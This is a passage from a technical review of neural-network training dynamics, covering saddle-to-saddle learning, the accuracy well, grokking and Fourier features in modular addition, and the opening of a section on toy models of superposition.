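It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary transformers. The model has one layer and one attention head, while ordinary transformers have many of both, and different heads could do different parts of the work. The model also lacks layer normalization, which rescales activations and could interfere with a mechanism that depends on embedding lengths. It has no residual connection to pass the current token's embedding directly to the output, so the current token can affect the prediction differently from earlier tokens only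 through attention. This may make attention's role look larger than it usually is. The separation into stages also depends on small initial weights.

### Redistribution and new learning

The term "dilution" is partly accurate in suggesting that something the network already learned becomes more spread out. When the current token is rare, attention moves from one token to several, and the coefficients along the existing line change. The network also keeps what it learned about frequencies. At the critical point after redistribution, its predictions averaged over all current tokens still give the frequent token a probability of 0.75.

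But the network also learns to distinguish frequent tokens from rare ones during redistribution. In the four-token example with ρ = 0.8, the loss (in natural-log units) is 0.84 at the second saddle, where every prediction is the same. It would be 0.53 at the critical point after redistribution. The lowest possible loss is 0.34, which requires telling the rare tokens apart. Redistribution therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement still possible at the second saddle, without adding any direction to the embeddings.

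Effective rank would not detect the redistribution during focus and dilution. All the embeddings lie on one line in both stages, so their effective rank stays at 1 and rises only when they begin to spread in another direction.

The falling loss also distinguishes dilution from forgetting, which can look similar. As the attention model's focus weakens, its predictions improve. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, studied forgetting in very wide two-layer networks that learn a function of a single direction in the input. The first-layer weights quickly align with that direction. Under some conditions, slow changes in the second layer then reduce the alignment to zero, so the first layer loses the feature.

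### Learning one direction at a time

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that moving from one saddle to the next can make many kinds of network, not only those with attention, learn simple solutions before complex ones. A solution that a small network can reach also exists inside a larger network of the same kind, often as a saddle. Training from small weights can take the larger network to a solution that needs one unit (a neuron, convolutional kernel or attention head), then to one that needs two, and so on. The loss stays nearly flat around each saddle and drops quickly between them.

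In networks whose output is linear in each layer's weights, the data determine which directions the weights grow along first. The weights grow along different directions at rates $s_1 > s_2 > \dots$, which measure how strongly each input direction correlates with the desired output. (This is also why deep linear networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones.) If the weights start at size $\varepsilon$, then when the fastest direction reaches a size of about 1, the second has only reached about $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the second direction grows half as fast as the first, it has reached about 0.01.

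All the hidden neurons align with the fastest direction, so the first thing such a network learns occupies one direction but involves every neuron. In networks that depend quadratically on the first-layer weights, including a simplified form of attention without softmax, random differences between the initial weights instead let one unit grow far ahead of the others, so the early solution occupies only that unit.

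In the linear case, each stage adds a new direction to those already in use, so nothing is redistributed. The attention model has an extra step between additions, in which the coefficients along the old direction change and the loss falls.

### The accuracy well

Small initial weights can also make accuracy rise, fall and rise again. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) reports this in several kinds of network, including ones trained to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. The pattern occurred on training data as well as test data, so overfitting does not explain it.

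The first rise in accuracy happens while the loss is almost unchanged. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, however small the scores are. Training adds a small signal toward the right answers, and once that signal exceeds the random scores from initialization, many classifications become correct.

Training then reaches what Gusev and colleagues call a degeneracy bottleneck. In a two-layer linear network, different parts of the signal grow at different rates, and the fastest soon outweighs the rest. If only one direction matters, the class scores for every input are multiples of the same list of numbers. The network can then choose at most two classes, one for positive multiples and one for negative. With ten equally common digits, its accuracy could not exceed 20%.

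In the last stage, recruitment, other directions grow large enough to affect the answers again. Accuracy recovers and the loss falls substantially. In a network with one hidden layer trained on digits, the effective share of hidden neurons contributing to the class scores and the variety of predicted classes both dropped sharply around the point of lowest accuracy, then rose during the recovery.

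This resembles the second half of the pattern because more neurons take part as performance improves. But recruitment restores or adds predictive directions that were too weak to matter at the bottleneck, and there is no evidence that information in the dominant direction spreads to more neurons. Participation also recovers at the same time as accuracy, so it would give little warning.

Small initial weights are not enough to produce a well. On the digits, a linear classifier with one weight matrix showed no well, while versions with two or three matrices showed one, even though all three can represent the same functions. The scale of the initial weights still matters a great deal. As Gusev and colleagues increased it, the separate stages tended to merge into a steadier rise.

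## Modular addition: how Fourier structure forms before test accuracy rises

The one-layer transformer's predictions improved as its attention shifted. By contrast, networks that learn modular addition can change a lot internally while their accuracy on unseen examples stays close to zero. Researchers can follow these changes in unusual detail because they know how the trained network calculates its answers.

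Addition modulo *p*, where *p* is usually prime, works like adding hours on a clock with *p* hours. The result is the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. The network receives two numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, scores each of the *p* possible answers, and trains on only some of the *p*² pairs. It could memorise those pairs, but that would not help it with the rest.

### Adding with waves

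Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer solves the task. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, so counting from 0 to *p* goes round the circle *k* times. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, it then combines the two numbers using

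$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar identity for the sine. The output weights turn the results into a score for each possible answer *c*, added up over frequencies:

$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_k A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $A_k$ is the strength of frequency *k*. If *p* is prime, each cosine equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for every other. The network never has to calculate a remainder, because 8 and 1 are at the same angle on a circle of seven.

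For 3 + 5 modulo 7, a single wave with *k* = 1 and strength 1 gives these scores:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With *p* = 113 the gap would be less than 0.002, so adding several frequencies helps. Their waves all peak at the right answer but have different values elsewhere. For *p* = 7, adding the waves for *k* = 2 and *k* = 3 raises the right answer's score to 3 and gives every wrong answer −0.5.

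### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues mainly studied a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. Its training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but its test accuracy took about 10,000 epochs to do so. The finished network relied on five key frequencies. Removing any one of them from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

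They then used these frequencies to examine earlier points in training. For both progress measures, they rewrote the network's scores as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*, deleted some of the waves, and recalculated the loss.

To compute restricted loss, the researchers kept only the constant term and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies. This loss falls when those waves alone start to give good answers. To compute excluded loss, they deleted the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should involve many frequencies, so deleting five would hardly affect them. Excluded loss rises if the network comes to rely on the key frequencies even for pairs it had memorised.

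| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network still answers the training pairs correctly but relies less on memorising and more on the wave solution. The sum of the squared weights falls in this phase, which suggests that weight decay drives the change, since the wave solution needs smaller weights than memorising does. Restricted loss begins to fall well before test loss, so the rest of the network must still be worsening the answers to unseen pairs. Weight decay removes this remainder during cleanup. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization.

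The researchers also tracked the Gini coefficient of the Fourier components, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all components are equally large and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all of the total. It rose sharply during cleanup, so the network was becoming concentrated in fewer frequencies just as its test loss fell.

Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the fully trained network. These measures are therefore better suited to explaining a training run after it ends than to predicting its course.

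### Useful structure in a network that still fails

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) tested how much of the solution exists by the end of memorization. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 97. When training accuracy first reached 99%, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0%. Swaroop then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's input weights and the phase (the horizontal shift) of its input and output waves. Replacing all the weights with clean waves at these frequencies and phases gave an accuracy of about 85%.

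This procedure supplies part of the solution by forcing every neuron's weights into waves of equal size, but it can't supply the phases. Applying it to random weights gave only chance accuracy, about 1%, so the network must have learned useful phases while it still failed on every unseen pair. When Swaroop kept the learned wave sizes and biases, the rebuilt networks did considerably worse, so the network had apparently not yet learned good values for those.

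This structure does not guarantee that a network will ever grok. Swaroop also trained networks on data with 30% of the labels wrong. The networks' final accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.4%, but the clean waves built from them scored 95.8%.

Another way to look for unused structure is to replace only the output layer, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) did in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* for networks with 512 hidden neurons learning addition modulo 31. They also measured the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in hidden activations that depends only on *a* + *b*. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, this share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, a significant increase given that even an ideal network of a closely related type would reach only 0.4. Meanwhile, training loss varied by less than 8%, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

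A new output layer, fitted only to the training pairs, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 6,500. The network's own output layer needed at least 3,000 more updates to reach the same accuracy. The hidden neurons therefore held a usable representation before the network used it well.

This order does not always hold. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained transformers, the refitted output layer reached 50% accuracy later than the network itself in all 30 runs. Their training method was unusual because it moved the weights a fixed distance at each update, however small the gradient was.

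### How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

These experiments show that waves appear early, but not why a neuron settles on a particular one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, answer this for networks with one hidden layer. In their main experiments, *p* is 23 and there are 512 neurons. Each neuron has an input weight θ[*j*] for every number *j*, which applies to both inputs, and an output weight ξ[*j*] for every answer *j*. After training on all pairs, each neuron's weights follow a single frequency:

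$$\theta[j] = \alpha\cos(wj+\varphi), \qquad \xi[j] = \beta\cos(wj+\psi), \qquad \psi = 2\varphi.$$

The doubled phase is what makes a neuron useful. Suppose that the neuron squares its total input, as He and colleagues assume in most of their theory. Squaring cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) produces several terms, including cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output wave gives a term proportional to

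$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c) + 2\varphi - \psi\big),$$

which peaks at the right answer if ψ = 2φ. The unwanted terms mostly cancel across neurons whose phases are evenly spaced.

At the start, a neuron's random weights contain all 11 possible frequencies. Each frequency *k* has an input size $\alpha_k$, an output size $\beta_k$ and a misalignment $D_k = 2\varphi_k - \psi_k$. While the weights are small, these change according to

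$$\frac{d\alpha_k}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha_k\beta_k\cos D_k, \qquad \frac{d\beta_k}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha_k^2\cos D_k,$$

$$\frac{dD_k}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta_k - \frac{\alpha_k^2}{\beta_k}\right)\sin D_k .$$

The equations for each frequency don't involve the other frequencies, so at this stage no frequency slows another's growth. One grows faster than the rest, which He and colleagues call a competition.

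A frequency grows from the start if its phase misalignment is less than a quarter turn, because the cosine of the misalignment is then positive. If the misalignment is larger, the frequency shrinks at first. Under the third equation, the phases move towards alignment as long as $\alpha_k$ is less than twice $\beta_k$, as it is when they start out equal. A badly aligned frequency can therefore recover, but it starts growing later.

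Initial size matters because doubling the size of an aligned frequency quadruples its growth rate. For example, suppose two aligned frequencies start with output sizes of 0.001 and 0.0008, and each input size is √2 times the output size, a ratio that the equations preserve. When the first has grown to 0.01, the second is at 0.0029. When the first reaches 0.1, the second is at 0.0038, so the first has gone from 25% larger than the second to 26 times as large.

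He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one closest to alignment will dominate with high probability. They compare this to a lottery because the outcome is already present in the random initial weights. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect among whole neurons and attention heads.

The theory applies to networks with small weights and neurons that square their input, trained on all pairs. Neurons in the experiments use ReLU instead, which puts a little of the signal at multiples of the main frequency, such as 3*k* and 5*k*. This may explain why the input weights in Swaroop's networks looked more like square waves than cosines, because a square wave is a cosine plus smaller waves at odd multiples of its frequency.

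*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that each neuron also concentrates on one frequency in a generalised version of the task, such as adding one pair of numbers modulo 3 and another modulo 5. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with a single neuron need not settle on one frequency.

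### Weight decay prunes the remaining frequencies

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs and added weight decay. They divide the result into three stages.

The first stage was memorization, which lasted until about step 2,200. Training mainly reduced the loss, and the weights grew. The network first learned pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as (3, 5) and (5, 3). Accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero before the network learned them too. By the end of the stage, test accuracy was around 70%, but only because the network treats (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) identically. It still failed on test pairs whose mirror image it had not seen.

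Each neuron already had a leading frequency by then, but its other frequencies had grown too. The missing training pairs disturb the clean growth seen with complete data, leaving what He and colleagues call a perturbed Fourier solution.

In the next stage, up to about step 10,000, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay pruned the other frequencies, and test loss dropped sharply. After that, the training loss was so small that weight decay became the main force on the weights. The weights shrank and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

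He and colleagues measured concentration with the inverse participation ratio, which is 1 divided by the participation ratio of the squared Fourier coefficients. The inverse participation ratio increased considerably during memorisation, so neurons began to concentrate on one frequency before the network could generalise.

These stages differ somewhat from those of Nanda and colleagues. In the transformer, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, whereas in the smaller network the weights grew until about step 10,000. The architecture, the modulus and the share of pairs used for training all differ, so the discrepancy has no single obvious cause. In both studies, though, test loss drops while weight decay removes components that the final solution does not need.

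### Where the waves come from

He et al. start by splitting the weights into waves, because earlier work had shown that waves solve the task. They assume that frequencies are the right things to track, and their equations explain which frequency dominates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data.

Probability signatures are conditional probabilities that can be calculated from the training examples before training begins. One signature gives the probability of each answer given only the first number. In modular addition with all pairs present, every answer has probability 1/*p*, so this signature cannot guide training. The joint signature is more informative because it gives the probability of each combination of second number *b* and answer *c* for a given first number *a*. That probability is 1/*p* if *c*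 = *a* + *b* (mod *p*) and zero otherwise.

The joint signature, written as a matrix, shifts a list of *p* numbers by *a* places and divides each by *p*. With *p* = 7 and *a* = 2, for example, the third entry moves to the front and the first two go to the back. Most lists look different after a shift, but a wave keeps its frequency and changes only in phase. The Fourier waves are therefore eigenvectors of every shift.

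When the weights are small, the joint signature determines the largest remaining part of the gradient. Writing the weights as sums of waves therefore splits the training equations into a separate set for each frequency. For one neuron and one frequency, let *u* and *v* be the input waves for the two numbers and *w* the output wave, each a complex number that records size and phase. Then

$$\dot u \approx C w\bar v - \lambda u, \qquad \dot v \approx C w\bar u - \lambda v, \qquad \dot w \approx C u v - \lambda w .$$

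The dot means rate of change, the bar reverses a phase, *C* is a positive constant and λ is the strength of weight decay.

In these equations, weight decay also matters before pruning, because it sets how large a frequency must be to grow. If all three waves have the same size *m* and their phases match, *m* changes at the rate $Cm^2 - \lambda m$, so it grows only if it is larger than λ/*C*. If this threshold is 0.01, a frequency that starts at 0.012 grows and one that starts at 0.008 shrinks towards zero. Some neurons may have no frequency above the threshold. In networks with 2,000 neurons learning addition modulo 113, Wang and colleagues found that most neurons shrank towards zero, while the few that grew were strongly concentrated on one frequency.

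They compared the simplified equations with real training on a small network with *p* = 7 and 50 neurons, starting both from the same weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those settled on the same frequency in both. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would be right a third of the time, so this is good agreement, though the sample is only about 25 neurons.

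Better evidence comes from XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit in binary. Its joint signatures share a different set of eigenvectors, the Hadamard patterns, whose values differ only in sign. Wang and colleagues predicted that networks learning XOR would develop these patterns instead of Fourier waves, and their trained network did.

The derivation strictly applies only to small weights and the complete set of pairs, although Wang and colleagues estimate the errors from missing pairs and wrong labels. It also requires an activation function that curves at zero. Tanh does not, which is how they explain why their tanh networks generalised poorly. But Swaroop's tanh networks reached 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, possibly because they had biases, which can shift a neuron's input away from zero to where tanh curves.

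### Concentration increases at the end

What forms early in modular addition is a leading frequency in each neuron, together with matching input and output phases. It does not go on to spread across more frequencies. The late stage concentrates each neuron further, which is the opposite of redistribution, so the pattern fails here at the level of single neurons. (Different neurons can have different frequencies, so the number that the whole network uses is a separate question.)

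In the late stage, the network replaces one way of answering the training pairs with another, rather than copying old information or adding new. Weight decay removes what remains of the old method. The Fourier structure begins to form before test accuracy rises, but the final increase in its concentration mostly happens during that rise.

This conclusion depends on measuring spread across frequencies rather than individual numbers. A neuron with random, normally distributed weights for 23 numbers has a participation ratio of about 6 across the 11 frequencies and about 8 across the 23 numbers. If its weights become a pure cosine, the ratio drops to 1 across frequencies but rises to about 15 across numbers, so measuring only across numbers would make the neuron appear to have spread out. Frequencies are the better choice because, as the probability signatures show, they are the components that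 grow or shrink independently during early training.

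## Modular addition: why a trained network uses few frequencies or many

A network that learns modular addition usually ends up with one main frequency in each neuron, but this does not determine how many frequencies the whole network uses. All its neurons could share one frequency, or together they could cover all (*p* − 1)/2 possible frequencies. A network could therefore start using more frequencies late in training even if each neuron still has only one main frequency.

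### Different neurons settle on different frequencies

He, Wang and colleagues found that a neuron's random initial weights largely determine its main frequency, so the neurons spread over the frequencies as if each had drawn one independently at random. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that with suitable random initial weights and training on all pairs, every frequency is equally likely to become a given neuron's main frequency. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency would get about 47 neurons, and the chance that any frequency is left out is negligible.

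This diversification helps the network answer correctly. Suppose that each neuron squares its total input and applies the same weights to both numbers. A group of such neurons with frequency *k* and evenly spaced phases then gives answer *c* a score proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The second factor is the wave that peaks at the right answer, but the first is close to zero when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, so the group contributes almost nothing for such pairs. With *p* = 23 and *a* − *b* = 11, the first factor is 0.005 for *k* = 1 but 0.98 for *k* = 2. Each frequency is weak for different pairs, so a network with several frequencies can cover them all.

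In a network with separate weights for the two inputs, the phases can vary independently and the first factor averages out. The neurons' errors cancel and the right answer gets the highest score, which the paper calls a majority vote.

### The largest margin uses every frequency

For a given pair of numbers, the margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. A network's margin is the smallest of these margins over all pairs. Larger weights give larger scores, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same overall size.

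In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out which networks have the largest possible margin. Their theorem applies when the network has one hidden layer of at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons that square their inputs, and the data include every pair of numbers. In every network with the largest margin, each active neuron has a single frequency, and each frequency has at least one neuron.

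The first property holds because a neuron's contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is a product of three wave sizes (one for each input and one for the output). Suppose a neuron with all its weight in one frequency contributes 1. If it divides its squared weight equally between two frequencies, each wave shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83. The two products then add up to 0.71.

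The second property holds because the margin depends on the best wrong answer, so it is largest when all wrong answers score equally. Only an equal mixture of all frequencies achieves this. With *p* = 7 and a total strength of 3, the right answer scores 1.13 higher than the best wrong answer with one frequency, 2.40 higher with two of equal strength, and 3.5 higher with all three equally strong.

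The result depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues add up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. A squaring neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights, so eight neurons of half the size can replace one full-sized neuron. The sum of cubes stays the same, but the sum of squares doubles. The theorem therefore does not cover ordinary weight decay, which favours fewer squaring neurons.

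In experiments with *p* = 71, a squaring network trained with the matching penalty approached the theoretical maximum margin. Each of its neurons had almost exactly one frequency, and together the neurons covered all frequencies. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of a neuron's power.

### A few frequencies already give a good margin

Most transformers that learn modular addition don't use every frequency. The one Nanda and colleagues mainly studied relied on five of 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) explains why so few can be enough.

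They model the network's scores as the sum of *m* waves of equal strength, with frequencies chosen at random. For modulus *n*, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For example, with δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough for *n* = 113, and eight are enough for *n* = 1,130, even though there are ten times as many to choose from. The number needed grows only like log *n* because each additional random frequency makes it much less likely that some wrong answer scores well on all of them.

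McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies used by trained networks over a wide range of moduli, and the counts closely fit logarithmic curves. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding instead used all the frequencies, as the margin theorem predicts. Adding a learned embedding or another hidden layer sharply reduced the number. A single frequency can also solve the task, but its margin is small and networks rarely learn this solution.

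The theorem shows that a few frequencies are enough, but not that training will stop at a few. At least for modulus 113, the embeddings in these experiments had room for all 56 frequencies. They had 128 dimensions, and a cosine and a sine for each frequency would take up only 112, so lack of space doesn't explain why a network uses only a few.

Weight decay is a more likely reason. Once a few frequencies give the right answer nearly all the probability, another one barely lowers the loss, but weight decay still penalises the weights it needs. Without a learned embedding, each neuron has its own weight for every input number and can develop any frequency independently of the others. In a transformer, all the neurons receive their input through the same learned embedding, so if weight decay removes a frequency from the embedding, none of them can use it. This would explain why the embedding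 matters so much, though it does not directly explain the effect of extra hidden layers.

### Do similar neurons push each other apart?

Random initial weights would produce diversity even if the neurons did not affect each other. In 2025, Tian proved that in two-layer networks they do, through what Tian calls repulsion. Put the activations of all neurons on the training examples into a matrix *F*, with one column per neuron, and let η be the strength of weight decay. The interaction between neurons *j* and *l* depends on an entry of

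$$B = (F^{\top}F + \eta I)^{-1}.$$

If the two neurons' activations are similar after removing what the other neurons account for, the entry $B_{jl}$ is negative and training tends to push the two neurons apart. Intuitively, this is because a second copy of a feature adds little that the output layer can use. In a network of two neurons with activation vectors of length 1 and very weak weight decay, the entry is about −0.67 when their overlap is 0.5 and −4.7 when it is 0.9.

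Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, tested when this becomes visible in networks with 2,048 neurons learning addition modulo 71. At each of five checkpoints, Xu took the 200 most similar pairs of neurons and checked whether the sign of $B_{jl}$ matched the theorem. With squaring neurons, the share of pairs that matched rose from 86.5% at epoch 50 to 95.5% at epoch 175 and 98.5% at epoch 300. It passed 95% about 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%. With ReLU neurons, the order was reversed. In the one run that Xu checked, 99.5% of pairs matched at epoch 300, whereas ReLU networks typically needed about 530 epochs to reach 99% test accuracy.

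These percentages probably don't show when repulsion begins. The sign rule follows from the algebra of matrix inversion, so it holds for any activations, including those of an untrained network. An exact calculation would give 100% at every checkpoint, and the shortfall most likely comes from approximation or rounding. (Xu did use an approximation, and checked it on ten pairs at epoch 175.)

The most similar pairs of neurons also became more alike during training. Their median similarity in the squaring networks rose from 0.20 to 0.64, so repulsion was too weak to keep all the neurons distinct. It is unknown how much repulsion adds to the diversity that random initial weights already provide.

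### Regularization changes how many frequencies take part

Two networks can learn the same task equally well but use different numbers of frequencies. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh, 2026) compared several kinds of regularization in networks with two layers of 512 ReLU neurons. The networks trained on half of the pairs modulo 97, where there are 48 frequencies.

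The networks did not generalise within 100,000 epochs when weight decay was weak (0.001). With a weight decay of 0.1, they grokked at around epoch 15,500 and then reached 100% test accuracy, and two or three frequencies dominated.

The third method adds a penalty on activations instead of relying on weight decay alone. For an activation vector *h* with *d* coordinates, the penalty is proportional to

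$$\frac{1}{d}\big(\lVert h\rVert - \sqrt d\,\big)^2,$$

which keeps the vector's length near √*d*. These networks grokked at around epoch 2,460. They recruited frequencies one after another, starting with the lowest, and ended with about ten neurons for each frequency, which is close to an even division of 512 neurons among 48 frequencies.

This recruitment looks like addition rather than redistribution, because frequencies join one at a time and nothing indicates that information moves from early ones to later ones. Tiwari and colleagues also call their evidence correlational, since the penalty simultaneously changes the length of activations, the curvature of the loss and the number of directions in use.

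Some of their numbers look inconsistent. They give the grokking time with the penalty as 2,460 epochs in one comparison and 6,167 in another that appears to use the same setup. They also report effective ranks above 400, supposedly measured on batches of 256 inputs, but the effective rank of such a batch can't exceed 256. The frequency patterns don't depend on those ranks.

### An equalizing learning rule

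The algorithm that updates the weights can have a similar effect. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 31. Their standard method was Adam with weight decay. In the modified version, they rescaled the gradient of each first-layer neuron's incoming weights to the same length without changing its direction.

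The researchers calculated an effective number of neurons from the participation ratio of the lengths of the neurons' outgoing weights. Equalizing the gradients raised this number from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

The standard method concentrates the computation because Adam rescales the sum of the gradient and the weight decay term. If a neuron's gradient is small, decay makes up most of the sum and the neuron shrinks until it hardly affects the output. Equalizing the gradients prevents this. Sager and colleagues confirmed the explanation by rescaling each neuron's decay instead of its gradient, which spread the computation just as widely. When they equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged, the computation stayed concentrated.

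The equalized networks also depended on more of the 15 available frequencies. The researchers deleted the strongest frequencies from the input weights and measured test accuracy:

| Strongest frequencies removed | Standard rule | Equalized gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 91% |
| 4 | 44% | 73% |
| 6 | 19% | 46% |
| 8 | 6% | 23% |

With equalized gradients, the network as a whole spread over more frequencies and more neurons, but each neuron became more specialised. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency accounted for 67% of the neuron's input power under the standard rule and 88% with equalized gradients. Measuring only single neurons would therefore have given the wrong impression of the network.

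### Grokked and steadily trained networks

Grokking might also affect how a network represents the task. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that grok with networks whose test accuracy rises soon after their training accuracy. Both kinds had one hidden layer and trained on 70% of the pairs modulo 113. They differed only in the size of their initial weights; larger initial weights delay generalisation.

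Both kinds of network learned the same features. The average inverse participation ratio over Fourier components was 0.43 in grokked networks and 0.53 in steadily trained ones. This version of the measure counts sine and cosine as separate components, so a neuron with equal amounts of both at a single frequency would score 0.5.

The encodings could differ, though. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and measured how quickly accuracy fell as they removed more. Steadily trained networks could lose more weights before failing if their initial weights were smaller, but the size of the initial weights made no significant difference among grokked networks.

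In the most extreme case, a steadily trained network lost 95% of its weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. This is weaker evidence of a difference in encoding than it seems, because the result required ten times as much weight decay as the main comparison. The inverse participation ratio also fell by nearly a factor of ten, so the Fourier features were breaking down rather than being encoded more efficiently.

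The advantage of steady training also disappeared when the researchers increased the batch size from 64 to 200. Grokked and steadily trained networks can therefore encode the same features differently, but whether they do depends on the training settings.

### The spectrum after grokking

If features in modular addition formed in a few frequencies and later spread, a network that had grokked with a few frequencies would gradually add others. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, measured the remaining frequencies in one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97. They averaged spectra measured after grokking and selected the 21 Fourier components that held 99% of the energy. Before grokking, 9.5% to 15.9% of the energy lay outside this set. After grokking, the share was below 0.4% in all five runs and stayed there for another 5,000 steps.

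This is evidence against spreading to new frequencies, but energy could still have shifted within the selected set. The measure would not change if one of the 21 components held most of the energy at first and all 21 held equal amounts later. In each run, the reported share is also the same to five decimal places at grokking and 5,000 steps later, which would be surprising if training had continued to change the weights. Both values may come from the same measurement.

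Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, found a change that looks more like spreading. In Musat's theory, once a network has memorised its training data, weight decay moves it in the direction that reduces the sum of squared weights fastest while the training loss stays near zero. For example, a model with two weights that learns to add from the single example 1 + 1 = 2 first reaches weights of about 0 and 2, which fit the example but fail on other sums. Weight decay then moves them towards 1 and 1, which fit equally well, have a smaller sum of squares and work for all numbers.

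Musat simulated these dynamics for addition modulo 37 in a network with 512 hidden neurons. The simulation always used the best possible output weights, so the training loss was zero from the start. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. In the one run Musat shows in detail, the Fourier components were closer in size at the end than at the beginning, and different frequencies occupied different groups of neurons.

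However, this evening-out does not undo an earlier concentration on a few frequencies. The simulation started from random weights, whose Fourier components would differ in size by only about 3%, and all the frequencies were still present at the end.

Musat studied a network with one hidden layer and no separate embedding, and networks of this kind tend to use every frequency. Truong and colleagues studied transformers, which tend to use few. The two results are compatible, and neither shows a network going from few frequencies to many after it has generalised.

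The number of effective neurons doesn't show late spreading either. Under the standard learning rule, Sager and colleagues' networks used nearly all 256 neurons equally when they first fitted the training data. The effective number fell to around 160 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, then hardly changed.

Manning-Coe and colleagues found one hint of late spreading. Their grokking networks were easiest to compress right after the plateau in test accuracy and became harder to compress later. The computation might have spread over more weights, but they did not test whether it used more frequencies.

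Redistribution does occur when the learning rule changes. Sager and colleagues let a network grok under the standard rule and then started equalizing its gradients. Its effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to more than 243 within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. The effects of deleting single neurons also became more even, so the change was not limited to the sizes of the weights. When they kept the standard rule, the number stayed at about 154, and in separate runs it held steady for 200,000 epochs.

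## Toy models of superposition: sharing a few dimensions among more features

The embeddings of networks that learn modular addition often have room for every frequency, but a network with more features than dimensions can add a new feature only by leaving less room for the old ones. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model of this. Because they chose the features, they know what the network should represent and can calculate how much room each feature has.

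### The model

The input is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high *S* means sparse features. The network compresses the list into *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature *i*, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants called biases. The loss is

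$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature *i*.

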